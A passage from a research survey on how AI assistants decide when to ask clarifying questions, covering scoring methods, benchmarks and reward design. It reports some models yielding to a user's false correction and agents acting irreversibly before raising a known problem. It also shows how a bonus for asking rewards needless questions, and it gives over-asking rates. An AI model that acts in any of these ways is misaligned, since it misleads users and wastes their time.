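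The calculations so far assume that a wrong guess is final. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also covers the case where the assistant acts now and acts again after the user corrects it. Suppose the assistant shows a draft, and having to correct a wrong name reduces its value to the user by 0.2. The draft's expected value is then 1 − 0.2 × (1 − p), which is 0.9 when the Sams are equally likely and higher when they aren't. Showing the draft is never worse than asking. But if users overlook half of the wrong names, asking is better whenever p is below about 0.91.

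An answer can also have value because it gives permission. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), the value of information can't be positive unless the answer changes the assistant's beliefs, what it is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions. The answer to "Delete all 4,000?" can change what the assistant is authorised to do even if the assistant has understood the request perfectly.

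In everyday tasks, all these payoffs are rough estimates. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this by using planning problems that a program can solve exactly. In its benchmark, Ask2Decide, an agent has incomplete records and can question an operator who has the missing facts. The program calculates the regret for each fact, meaning how much worse the decision is without it, so no human has to judge whether a question looked useful. But few requests to an assistant have a best solution that anyone can compute.

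### Removing the answer

The value of information shows whether an answer should matter. To find out whether it did, an evaluator can use a counterfactual test, which compares what the model does with the answer and without it. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, describe one that they use as a reward in training:

1. The assistant asks a question, the user replies, and the assistant takes its next action, such as sending an email to Reed.
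2. The evaluator replaces the user's reply with a placeholder, "No information found."
3. The model calculates how probable that same action is after the real reply and after the placeholder. It doesn't write anything new, so random variation between runs can't cause a difference.
4. The evaluator subtracts one from the other.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For an action of L tokens, y1 to yL, the score is:

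shift = (1/L) × sum over k of [log P(yk | history, reply, earlier tokens) − log P(yk | history, placeholder, earlier tokens)]

Suppose Reed's address is a single token. If its probability is 0.98 after the reply "Reed" and 0.50 after the placeholder, the shift is log(0.98/0.50), or 0.67 with natural logarithms. If its probability is already 0.97 after the placeholder, the shift is only 0.01.

Kong and colleagues prove that the average score equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, meaning how much knowing one reveals about the other. Their proof compares the reply with an average over everything the user might have said, while the test compares it with the placeholder "No information found." A model may react to this placeholder as a message, for instance by asking again. The researchers report that other placeholders gave similar results.

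Some evidence suggests that the score identifies useful questions. Kong and colleagues sorted agents' actions in simulated customer service into good ones, meaningless ones and failures that still revealed something. The average shift was 0.380 after a good action and 0.017 after a meaningless one. Of the highest-scoring tenth of turns, 58.8% were questions about a specific missing detail and 12.4% were generic open questions.

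But the score does not depend on whether the action was right. If the user says "Reed" and this makes the model more likely to email Okafor, the score rises as much as if the model had become equally more likely to email Reed. This may be partly why models that the researchers trained on this score alone did much worse at their tasks. Repeating the answer also raises the score, because "Got it, Sam Reed!" is far more probable after "Reed" than after a placeholder. And since the formula averages over tokens, one important change may barely affect the score. In a 100-token email where only the address depends on the reply, averaging reduces a shift of 0.67 to about 0.007. An evaluator who cares about the recipient should score the address alone.

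CIGAsk, the training method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measures whether the reply points to the correct answer. It uses a frozen model, a copy that stays the same while the assistant is being trained, so the standard doesn't change as the assistant does. For a correct answer y*, the score is:

gain = log P_frozen(y* | history with the reply) − log P_frozen(y* | history without the reply)

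In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. One model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user only repeats the request, and the model gives the wrong figure, 131,028. Another model asks which period the user means, the user says 2019, and the model gives the right figure, 73,260. Adding the year raises the probability that the frozen model assigns to the right figure much more than repeating the request does.

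This test needs a correct answer to compare with. It also doesn't measure what the assistant did next, because the frozen model does the scoring. If the user says "Reed" and the assistant emails Okafor, the gain is still high because the question drew out the right information, even though the assistant ignored it.

The two scores can therefore disagree, as in these cases where the correct answer is Reed's address:

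| What happens | Shift in the assistant's next action | Frozen model's support for Reed |
|---|---|---|
| The user says "Reed", and the assistant switches from an even guess to Reed | Large | Rises |
| The user says "Reed", and the assistant emails Okafor, as it would have anyway | Near zero | Rises |
| The user says "Reed", and the assistant misreads this as a reason to choose Okafor | Large | Rises |
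| The assistant asks about tone, and the user says "Friendly" | Large if the wording changes | Near zero |
| The request already named Sam Reed, and the user repeats it | Near zero | Near zero |

### Swapping the answer

An evaluator can also replace the user's answer with a different one. In the answer-swap test, the request, the address book and the assistant's question stay the same, but the user replies "Reed" in some runs and "Okafor" in others. Each email should go to the person the user named.

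Suppose there are 20 runs with each reply. An assistant that always emails Reed gets all 20 right with one reply and all 20 wrong with the other. One that picks at random gets about half right with each. Only an assistant that uses the answer will get nearly all 40 right. The test doesn't require the model's probabilities, so it also works on commercial assistants that don't reveal them.

Both replies must be plausible. If the calendar entry for the meeting lists only Sam Reed, "Okafor" contradicts it, and an assistant is right to stop and point this out. The evaluator must also decide beforehand which differences should matter. If an assistant asks where the user lives so it can find the right city office, "Amsterdam East" and "Amsterdam West" should lead to the same office.

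An assistant can pass this test and still ask needless questions. If it asks "What tone would you like?" before every email, "friendly" and "formal" will produce different emails, and removing the answer will change the email too. These tests show only whether the assistant used an answer, not why it asked.

### Comparing clear and ambiguous requests

To test why an assistant asks questions, an evaluator has to vary whether the request is ambiguous. Selectivity, the rate of asking on ambiguous requests minus the rate on clear ones, measures how much ambiguity affects how often the assistant asks.

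A high rate of asking questions proves nothing by itself. One CIGAsk baseline, a prompt that makes the model ask before it answers, produced questions on 100% of ambiguous requests and 100% of clear ones, so its selectivity was zero.

The clear and ambiguous requests should differ only in whether they are ambiguous. If the ambiguous requests in a test are mostly short and the clear ones mostly long, an assistant that asks whenever a request is short will appear to recognize ambiguity. In a good pair, both requests say "Email Sam that the meeting moves to Friday", but the address book has one Sam for the clear request and more than one for the ambiguous request. The evaluator should count only questions about which Sam the user means, so that an assistant gets no credit for asking about tone.

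Small tests are unreliable. If an assistant asks a clarifying question on 90 of 100 ambiguous requests and 5 of 100 clear ones, the margin of error on its selectivity is about 7 percentage points. With only ten requests of each kind, the margin would be about 23 points.

Even a selective assistant can ask many needless questions if most requests are clear. Suppose it handles 1,000 requests, of which 50 are ambiguous. If it asks a clarifying question for 45 of the ambiguous requests and 48 of the 950 clear ones, more than half of its questions are unnecessary. Evaluators should therefore report how often the assistant asks questions for each kind of request, along with the share of requests that are ambiguous in ordinary use.

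Selectivity also counts every ambiguous request as deserving a question. In the two-Sams example, if Reed has a probability of 0.99, asking would raise selectivity even though guessing has the higher expected payoff.

### When would an answer improve the result?

Zhang and Choi avoid this problem by comparing a model's results with and without clarification. The tasks were answering factual questions, translating English sentences into French, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the translation task, for example, "trunk" might mean part of a car or a large chest, which have different names in French.

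Researchers scored answers to factual questions in two ways. One used the reading that a person had originally given the question, which tends to be the common one. The other gave every reading equal weight, much like an answer-swap test. When given a clarifying question and its answer, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, improved from 51.8% to 61.8% on the common readings and from 22.7% to 40.8% with equal weights. A test that uses only common readings therefore overstates how well guessing works for users who mean something else.

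An answer helps only if the model can use it. In translation, GPT-3 ranked the right version higher 50% of the time without clarification and 85.8% with it. The small model Llama 2 7B fell from 50% to 43.2%, which Zhang and Choi attribute to its poor translation ability.

A good system should ask where the model would otherwise be wrong and the answer would put it right. That excludes questions where the model lacks the facts. Zhang and Choi's method for finding the right cases, Intent-Sim, works as follows:

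1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It generates ten replies that a user might give.
3. A second model groups replies that mean the same thing.
4. The entropy of the groups is the estimate of how unclear the request is.

For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated users wanted the number of awards won and 20% wanted the number of nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If every simulated user had wanted the number of awards won, the entropy would have been zero, even if the model could not give that number correctly.

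Zhang and Choi used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to score how well each method ranked requests that would benefit from clarification above those that would not. Intent-Sim came first in four of the six combinations of task and model, but its scores ranged only from 0.501 to 0.628. Its best result was with GPT-3 answering factual questions, where clarifying the 30% of requests it ranked highest brought 49% of the improvement available from clarifying all of them, compared with about 30% for choosing at random. But a simpler method, which measures how much the model's own answers vary, also reached 49%.

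The models in this experiment are old, and they didn't have to write their own clarifying questions. GPT-3.5 was given all the possible readings and wrote both the questions and the replies used to measure improvement. The results therefore concern when to ask, and a model that had to rely on its own questions might gain less.

### Who decides what is ambiguous?

Every test of selectivity needs someone to label requests as clear or ambiguous. Zhang and Choi took their factual questions from AmbigQA, where people had labelled search questions and listed their possible readings. Tang and colleagues found many faults in those labels. AmbigQA treats "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous by adding different years to it, although "latest" already has one answer. It also splits "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" into two readings, although the user asked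 for two things. Other entries leave out plausible readings or contain wrong answers.

An assistant that answers the iPhone question directly would lose marks for not asking. To get more reliable labels, Tang and colleagues corrected 96 questions from the collection by hand and added four new ones.

They also argue that even perfect labels of this kind would not suit every model. They distinguish world ambiguity, which covers all the correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, which covers only those a particular model can supply. In their account, a valid clarification must lead to exactly one answer, and that answer must be correct for the original question. "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" passes for the *Jungle Book* question, but "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" fails because it changes the subject.

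Their method, CircleClar, uses this to estimate what a model knows. The model tries six times to list every plausible answer to a question. For each answer, it writes a clarified question that should lead to that answer, then answers the clarified question ten times. CircleClar keeps the original answer if it appears in at least six of the ten attempts and more often than any other answer. If no answers remain, the model should admit that it can't answer. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if two or more remain, it should ask a clarifying question.

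CircleClar recovered the models' answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. On the corrected questions, its F1 score was 74.1 for GPT-5.4-mini, against 63.9 for an older method that Tang and colleagues had adapted. For the stronger GPT-5.5, the older method scored higher, at 77.9 against 68.9. CircleClar can't recover readings that the model never lists, and it can accept a false answer if the model keeps making the same error.

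In a comparison that included Intent-Sim, most other methods of detecting ambiguity did little better than chance when the labels reflected what each model knew. Some of them had done well in earlier studies that used world ambiguity. A method can therefore score well or near chance depending on which kind of ambiguity the labels reflect.

If we judge questions by the model's knowledge, a model that knows less will have reason to ask less often. By this standard, a model that knows only the 2016 *Jungle Book* would be right to answer "Scarlett Johansson" without asking which film the user means, but a user who meant the 1967 film would still get the wrong name. A model may also know that there are two films without knowing both casts. Tang and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition, but asking which film the user means could still be useful if the assistant can look up the answer.

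An evaluator can report both world ambiguity, which is the better standard for judging how well an assistant serves its users, and model ambiguity, which is fairer for judging whether it acted sensibly on what it knew. Under either standard, people must still judge which readings are plausible. CIGAsk warns that its labels reflect the annotators' views, and that an assistant trained on them may work less well for people who phrase requests differently.

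Evaluators can avoid part of the dispute by creating the ambiguity themselves. If they put two Sams in an address book and choose one as the intended recipient, they know what information is missing and who has it. They still have to decide whether the rest of the conversation makes one Sam the obvious choice.

### Users who don't cooperate

Most of these tests use simulated users who answer promptly and correctly. In CIGAsk's main experiments, GPT-4o played the user and could see the user's true intent. CIGAsk's developers acknowledge that they haven't tested the method with vague or mistaken replies, or with human users.

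Clarifying questions are less useful when some users don't answer them. In the two-Sams example, suppose only half of users reply, and the assistant guesses when they don't. Each question still carries a penalty of 0.1 but prevents only half as many mistakes, so the threshold for asking falls from 0.95 to 0.90. An evaluation in which every user replies will favour assistants that ask too much.

The choice of simulated user can also affect the score. Kong and colleagues tested one of their trained assistants with different simulated users, changing nothing else. On the customer service tasks, its average success rate was 17.3% with GPT-4o-mini as the user, 20.3% with GPT-4o-mini given better instructions, and 21.5% with the stronger GPT-4.1. On another set of tasks, the scores hardly changed. An evaluator should try several kinds of user, including some who ignore the question, give the wrong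 name or say "whichever you think".

### When there is no single right answer

Rao and Daumé's results show that it is risky to compare a model's question with one "correct" question. Two experts who judged the same ten candidate questions agreed very little on which was best (kappa 0.15), but much more on which were acceptable (0.58). The question actually asked on the forum was both experts' first choice only 20% of the time. A fair test should accept any question that would draw out the missing information.

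Open-ended tasks have no single correct answer. Ten models asked for gift ideas may produce ten different lists, so the entropy of their answers is high even if any of the lists would please the user. Yang and colleagues found that some requests produce varied answers but don't need clarification, while others produce similar answers even though the request lacks essential information. They have another model decide when the entropy conflicts with a model's direct judgement of the request.

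The answer-swap test can still work on such tasks if people do the comparing. Suppose an assistant asks whether a resignation letter should be warm or formal, and the evaluator generates letters with each reply. Readers then see two unlabeled letters, one from each reply, and try to match them to the replies. They will be right about half the time if the assistant ignored the answer, and much more often if the assistant used it. To find out whether the answer also made the letter better, the evaluator needs to have users who want a warm letter choose between one written with their answer and one written without it.

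## Do current models ask when a request is unclear?

By default, most models that researchers have tested answer unclear requests far more often than they ask about them. Several of these models also ask unnecessary questions. The share of ambiguous requests that lead to a question ranges from under 1% to nearly 90%, and it depends heavily on how a study presents the choice between asking and answering.

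### Early measurements

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared one speaker's turns in conversations between people with turns GPT-3.5 wrote in that speaker's place. In one set of teacher-student chats, the model asked for clarification 84.8% less often than the people did.

GPT-3.5 also asked for clarification in different places than people did. Averaged over three collections, its agreement with people about where to clarify had a kappa of about 0.002, which is no better than chance. In the same comparison on one of the collections, two people agreed with each other significantly better. So the difference wasn't just that GPT-3.5 asked less often and saved its questions for the worst cases.

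*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found a similar imbalance in logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users clarified much more often than the assistants did and asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions. In conversations between two people, that ratio was 1.7. In 45% of their turns, the assistants answered more than the user had asked. Such an answer can reasonably replace a clarifying question if it covers the likely readings of the request, but the user then has to find the relevant part.

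### Judging a question ambiguous without asking about it

A model might fail to detect an ambiguity, or it might detect it and still not ask about it. Su and Cardie tried to separate these two cases using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 labelled ambiguous and 425 labelled clear. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family, most of them from 2023 and 2024.

In the first setting, the models simply had to answer each question. In the second, they had to say whether it was ambiguous, with a definition of ambiguity in the prompt. The third was an analysis of the answers from the first setting, in which another model, GPT-5-nano, recorded whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. These are the results for six of the models:

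| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

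(An appendix lists the two Claude models as version 4.5, so it is unclear which versions these were.)

The models called questions ambiguous far more often than they asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 called three quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked about roughly one in 300. However, the second column shows that the models recognized ambiguity less reliably than the paper's title, *Knowing but Not Showing*, implies. GPT-4.1 also called half of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished the two kinds. A model that calls most questions ambiguous when someone raises the possibility hasn't shown that it can recognize ambiguity. The better evidence that models can recognize ambiguity without asking about it comes from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, which were about 24 percentage points more likely to call a question ambiguous when it was ambiguous than when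 it was clear, but still almost never asked.

Some of the labels marking questions as clear may also be wrong, since Tang and colleagues found many faults in AmbigQA. In the first setting, the models were told to answer directly, which may have made them less likely to ask for clarification.

The small differences in asking rates deserve little weight because GPT-5-nano's labels were sometimes inconsistent. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to clear questions and no refusals or clarifying questions, yet classed only 93.4% as answers and nothing else. That discrepancy is larger than any asking rate in the table. Claude Haiku's slightly higher rate on clear questions therefore shows only that its few clarifying questions had no visible connection with ambiguity, not that it preferred to ask about clear questions.

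Su and Cardie also ran every test with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The models asked for clarification even less often with the passages. On ambiguous questions, Claude Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%.

Su and Cardie suspect that the models treat supporting passages as a sign that a question is answerable, without checking whether it still has several readings, because the passages mostly made models better at recognizing clear questions, while accuracy on ambiguous ones stayed flat or fell. Overall, however, nine of the ten models got better at telling the two kinds apart. For Claude Haiku, the gap between the share of ambiguous questions and the share of clear questions that it called ambiguous grew from 7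 to 25 percentage points. With the passages, most models judged ambiguity more accurately but asked about it less, so a failure to detect ambiguity is a weaker explanation for why they don't ask.

A model's questions don't even roughly follow its judgements of ambiguity, so something else, such as an instruction or a habit from training, must largely control whether it asks. A model that never asks may still be able to identify ambiguity when prompted. If a model asks because of a rule, it can probably justify the question afterwards, since GPT-4.1 found half of the clear questions ambiguous when prompted to look. Its explanation would therefore be poor evidence that ambiguity caused the question.

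Models also notice different kinds of ambiguity than people do. In their explanations, models attributed ambiguity to two people or things sharing a name more often than people did, and to missing scope less often. A question about fighting in the First World War, for example, is missing scope if it could refer to a continent or a single battle. The researchers studied by Wen and colleagues also left scope out of their first queries more often than any other detail.

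### Questions in a simulated shop

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on a task where the number of questions each request needs can be calculated. The model is small and dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often the best current models ask, but they clearly show how misleading a count of questions can be.

The researchers adapted recorded shopping dialogues. In one, a customer who has been looking at tops asks "How highly rated is that one?", and "that one" could mean any of seven items. The assistant sees the conversation and a list of the possible items, with their brands, prices, ratings, sizes and positions in the shop. It can ask about one of these attributes or name an item. A scripted customer always answers correctly. The assistant gains 1 point for naming the right item, loses 1 for naming the wrong one, and loses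 0.1 for each question, the same values as in the two-Sams calculation.

An oracle, a program that is given the item the customer means, counts the questions needed to identify it. Each question is about the attribute that best divides the remaining items, and the questions stop when only one item is left. Of the 2,483 test episodes, 1,701 needed no question and 782 were ambiguous.

The researchers first told the model only that it was a shopping assistant and should respond to the customer. They then compared this with fixed instructions and with several kinds of training:

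| Version of the model | Asked when nothing was unclear | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, free to respond as it liked | 51.9% | 26.1% | 0.486 |
| Told to answer at once | 0% | 0% | 0.584 |
| Made to ask once every time | 100% | 100% | 0.684 |
| Made to ask when its confidence was low | 0% | 59.8% | 0.646 |
| Trained to imitate the oracle | 0% | 100% | 0.938 |
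| Trained further with GRPO | 0% | 100% | 0.926 |
| Trained further with ArCHer | 0% | 100% | 0.918 |
| Trained further with BACE | 0% | 99.9% | 0.940 |

Without constraints on how it responded, the model asked questions about twice as often when the request was clear as when it was unclear, a selectivity of −26 percentage points. It also earned less than a version that never asked questions. About 87% of its questions ruled out none of the items.

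Most of these were not clarifying questions. The researchers counted any reply as a question if it ended in a question mark or began with a question word. In a separate set of 960 episodes, 368 first replies met this definition, but 234 of them were offers or follow-ups such as "Is there anything else you need help with?", and only 6 asked which item the customer meant. Even if all 6 came in the 343 ambiguous episodes, the model asked the necessary question in less than 2% of them. One reply said that a black coat in size L was in the customer's cart and then offered more help, and it was scored as a question about size.

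The 51.9% figure therefore mainly reflects a habit of ending replies with an offer. These offers are harmless, but an evaluator who counted question marks would conclude that this assistant often checks its understanding.

After training to imitate the oracle, the model asked in every ambiguous episode and in no clear one, and it stopped after the right number of questions 98% of the time. Further training with GRPO and ArCHer, two methods that learn from the points earned, made this model slightly worse on average. The paper's own method, BACE, keeps the imitating model fixed. That model writes a possible question and a possible answer, and a small trained component chooses between them. In the few episodes that needed three or more questions, BACE both stopped at the right time and named the right item 56% of the time, compared with 48% for imitation alone.

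However, the task made it unusually easy to decide whether to ask. In clear episodes the list contained only one item, so the model could learn to ask whenever it saw two or more. After only 150 training episodes, it was nearly perfect at deciding whether to ask. An assistant in a real shop would first have to find the items the customer might mean.

### After the user has replied

One clarifying question isn't always enough. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models would ask or answer across 6,120 simulated dialogues. The user begins with an ambiguous request, such as "Help me write a report", and then responds to a clarifying question in one of six ways. The assistant should answer if the user supplies the missing detail or declines to give any. It should generally ask another question if the user is vague, goes off topic, contradicts themselves or gets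 facts wrong.

Luo and colleagues' accuracy figures for the second turn also show how often models asked again:

| Model | Asked again after a vague reply | After a precise reply | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.8% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.5% | 51.3% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 30.8% | 59.3% |
| o3 | 73.3% | 44.1% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.7% | 6.2% | 40.2% |
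| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 3.4% | 27.1% |

All six models asked more after a vague reply than after a precise one, so they were responding to what the user had said. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom missed a necessary question, but it also asked again in nearly two thirds of the dialogues where the user had just supplied the detail. Some of those questions may have been reasonable, because one precise answer doesn't settle everything about a report. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again in 85.5% of cases where the user had declined to say more, which is harder to defend.

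Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little and that this gets worse as a dialogue lengthens. GPT-4.1's score fell from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second and 55.9% on the third. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 87.4% to 50.6% and then 20.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89.4% to 64.4% but recovered to 79.7% on the third turn, when Claude Sonnet 4.5's score also improved.

The scores appear to be cumulative, with the second turn counted as correct only when the first was correct too, which would explain much of the decline. For all ten models, the second-turn score is within one point of the first-turn score multiplied by the model's average accuracy across the six kinds of user. For GPT-4.1, that product is 77.7% × 72.1%, or 56.0%. The third turn involves only the four kinds of user who call for another question, so the scores of models that ask often can recover there.

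If this reading is right, GPT-4.1 did not ask less as the dialogue went on. It chose to ask on 78% of first turns and on 81% of second turns where the user's reply was unhelpful. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 87% to about 45%. So the evidence that models ask too little in longer dialogues is good for some small models and weak for the larger ones.

### Agents that should stop and check

The consequences of not asking are greater when a model can act. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. One task in each pair is complete and consistent, and the agent should do it. The other differs in a single respect, such as a missing detail, that should make the agent ask or refuse. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that chose at random without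 reading the task could average at most 25%.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models correctly acted on 80.6% of the tasks they should do and correctly held back on 59.1% of those they should not. Only Opus 4.7 did better at holding back than at acting. Gemini 3 Flash had the strongest tendency to act, scoring 91.7% on tasks it should do and 43.6% on those it should not.

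Two of the eight categories are closest to clarification. When a task lacked a necessary detail, models passed an average of 51% of pairs. When the requested action was ambiguous, they passed 39%, and 16 of the 17 models did worse here than on missing details. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 69.4% to 33.3%. One plausible explanation is that a missing detail often leaves a tool with an empty field, which is hard to overlook, while an ambiguous instruction still lets the agent fill in every field. If a user has two contacts named Sam, for example, the agent can email the wrong one without getting an error. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences between models mean little, but the pattern across models is fairly consistent.

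These scores count refusals as well as questions, so they don't measure how often the models ask. The models held back correctly in 58.5% of cases where the task would change something, such as sending an email, and in 61.8% of cases where it only required a report. This suggests that they give little weight to how serious a mistake would be, since an assistant that weighed the value of an answer would be more cautious before sending the email.

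In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information, so failing to notice the problem was also not the main explanation. Seven models pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other only after cancelling a flight, when it was too late for a question to save the booking.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) directly measured how often three models asked questions during office work. Each model had 100 sessions with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. Because every task lacked something, Claude's lower rate could mean either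 that it asked selectively, as the paper says, or that it missed more of the gaps. Distinguishing the two would require a matching set of complete tasks.

### When the user has to object

If a model guesses when it should ask, the user may still be able to correct it. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested both how models first respond and how they handle correction, using 2,511 maths problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. In one of the unanswerable problems, Faye arranges her crayons in 16 rows with −6 crayons in each. A person would probably ask whether the minus sign was a mistake, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated that Faye has −96 crayons.

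On the problems with an answer, the five models were right 85% to 98% of the time. On those without one, Phi-4 did best, declining to give a definite answer in 45% of cases, followed by Claude (42%), GPT-4o (41%), Mistral 7B (40%) and a version of DeepSeek-R1 (18%). These figures include replies that said the problem had no solution, so the models asked about the problem less often than the figures suggest. The researchers had told the models to mark a final answer, which may have encouraged them to give one. Many wrong replies still mentioned the difficulty, including an estimated 70% of Claude's and 42% of Phi-4's, according to an automatic check.

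The researchers then responded to each reply in three ways: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer repeated, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" The number 36 was never the right answer.

GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers to the ordinary problems, but also about three quarters of its wrong answers to the impossible ones. The DeepSeek model changed its answers much more often, correcting about half of its wrong answers to impossible problems but also abandoning between 31% and 43% of its correct answers to the ordinary ones. Claude kept 98% of its correct answers to the ordinary problems. On the impossible ones, it corrected at least a third of its mistakes when asked whether it was sure. When the user suggested 36, it corrected only 13% and gave 36 as the answer 1,127 times.

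Failing to ask can therefore cause problems even if the user is paying attention. GPT-4o would usually have repeated a wrong guess after the user objected to it. Claude might well have accepted a wrong correction from the user, which an evaluator could mistake for successful uptake.

### Coding agents and newer models

Coding agents provide the most evidence from everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As tasks became more complex, the rate at which it asked also rose faster than the rate at which users interrupted it.

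Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. A long, complex task also gives Claude more occasions to ask, even if the request is perfectly clear, because it involves more decisions. Claude Code's planning mode may also prompt some of the questions.

Claude's reasons for stopping are more informative, although Claude classified them itself. Only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 12% were to request missing passwords or access, and 11% were to get approval. Of the times users interrupted Claude, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude may have needed to ask a question before some of those interruptions, but the user may also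 have remembered something that no reasonable question would have brought up.

In tests on programming problems, *CONTRA* (2026) found that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, an older method, generates several programs from the same request and asks when they behave differently, which leads to many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA*'s own method, which filters questions before asking them, balanced the two errors better with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

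Newer models can clarify well when instructed to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real software commissions, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client without a limit, and then built the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent with the same notes answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions, Claude Fable 5.1 84.3% and Claude Opus 5 84.0%. Their software passed every test on 67%, 60% and 63% of the tasks, respectively.

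These scores are high for such complicated requests. But the instructions required the agents to clarify critical details, and every request was incomplete. Li and colleagues therefore measured how well the models learn what a client wants once they know they should ask. The results don't show whether the same models would ask without the instruction, or whether they would avoid unnecessary questions when a request is complete.

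### How one model can ask too little and too much

These studies disagree partly because the models had different tasks. Su and Cardie's models had to answer, and they hardly ever asked questions. Luo and colleagues' models had to choose between asking and answering, and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to 89% of the opening requests with a question. In Madge and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, the models were prompted to ask whenever an instruction might be unclear, and they asked hundreds of questions. None of these figures is a model's natural rate of asking, and an operator's system prompt can also change how often a model asks.

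The same model can ask too many questions overall and still ask too few when a request is ambiguous. The untrained shopping assistant asked something in 44% of all episodes, although only 31% were ambiguous, yet it asked nothing in three quarters of the ambiguous ones. This happened because its questions depended mostly on reaching the end of a reply, not on what the customer meant.

A model can ask readily in a conversation about what someone wants but rarely in the middle of a task. In Luo and colleagues' dialogues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually asked again after a vague reply, though it often did so after a precise one too. In the office tasks, where it had to interrupt its own work to ask, it asked in fewer than a quarter of sessions.

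Changing only how often such a model asks questions trades one error for the other. If the shopping assistant dropped its closing offers, it would stop bothering customers who had been clear, but it still wouldn't ask customers with unclear requests which jacket they meant.

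## What happens when a model is required or rewarded to ask?

The obvious way to fix a model that guesses too often is to instruct it to ask questions or reward it for asking them during training. Both usually produce more questions, but whether the extra questions address anything unclear depends on exactly what is rewarded.

### What a bonus for asking does

Suppose developers score a model on the result of its work and add a bonus, b, if it asks a question first. They also subtract a cost, c, for the user's time. If V is the expected result of acting at once and v is the value of information, the two options score:

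acting at once = V

asking first = V + v + b − c

Asking scores higher whenever v + b is greater than c. If b alone is greater than c, asking scores higher even when v is zero, so the model scores best by asking about every request, including those that are already clear.

The bonus also gives the model no reason to ask better questions. Every question earns the same b, so the rewards for "Sam Okafor or Sam Reed?" and "Could you tell me more?" differ only in v. If the request is clear, v is zero for both, so they earn the same reward and the model will probably keep writing whichever it already tended to write. If each further question earns the bonus again, the model gains by asking until some limit ends the conversation.

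The next table compares four rewards, using the payoffs from the two-Sams example: 1 for an email to the right Sam, −1 for an email to the wrong one, and 0.1 off for a question. When there are two Sams, each is equally likely to be the right one. The vague question is "Could you tell me more?", which gets no useful information, so the assistant still has to guess.

| Added to the result | Two Sams, acts at once | Two Sams, vague question | Two Sams, "Okafor or Reed?" | One Sam, acts at once | One Sam, vague question |
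|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 for any question | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 for a question about an ambiguous request | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 per bit of information about the recipient | 0 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 |

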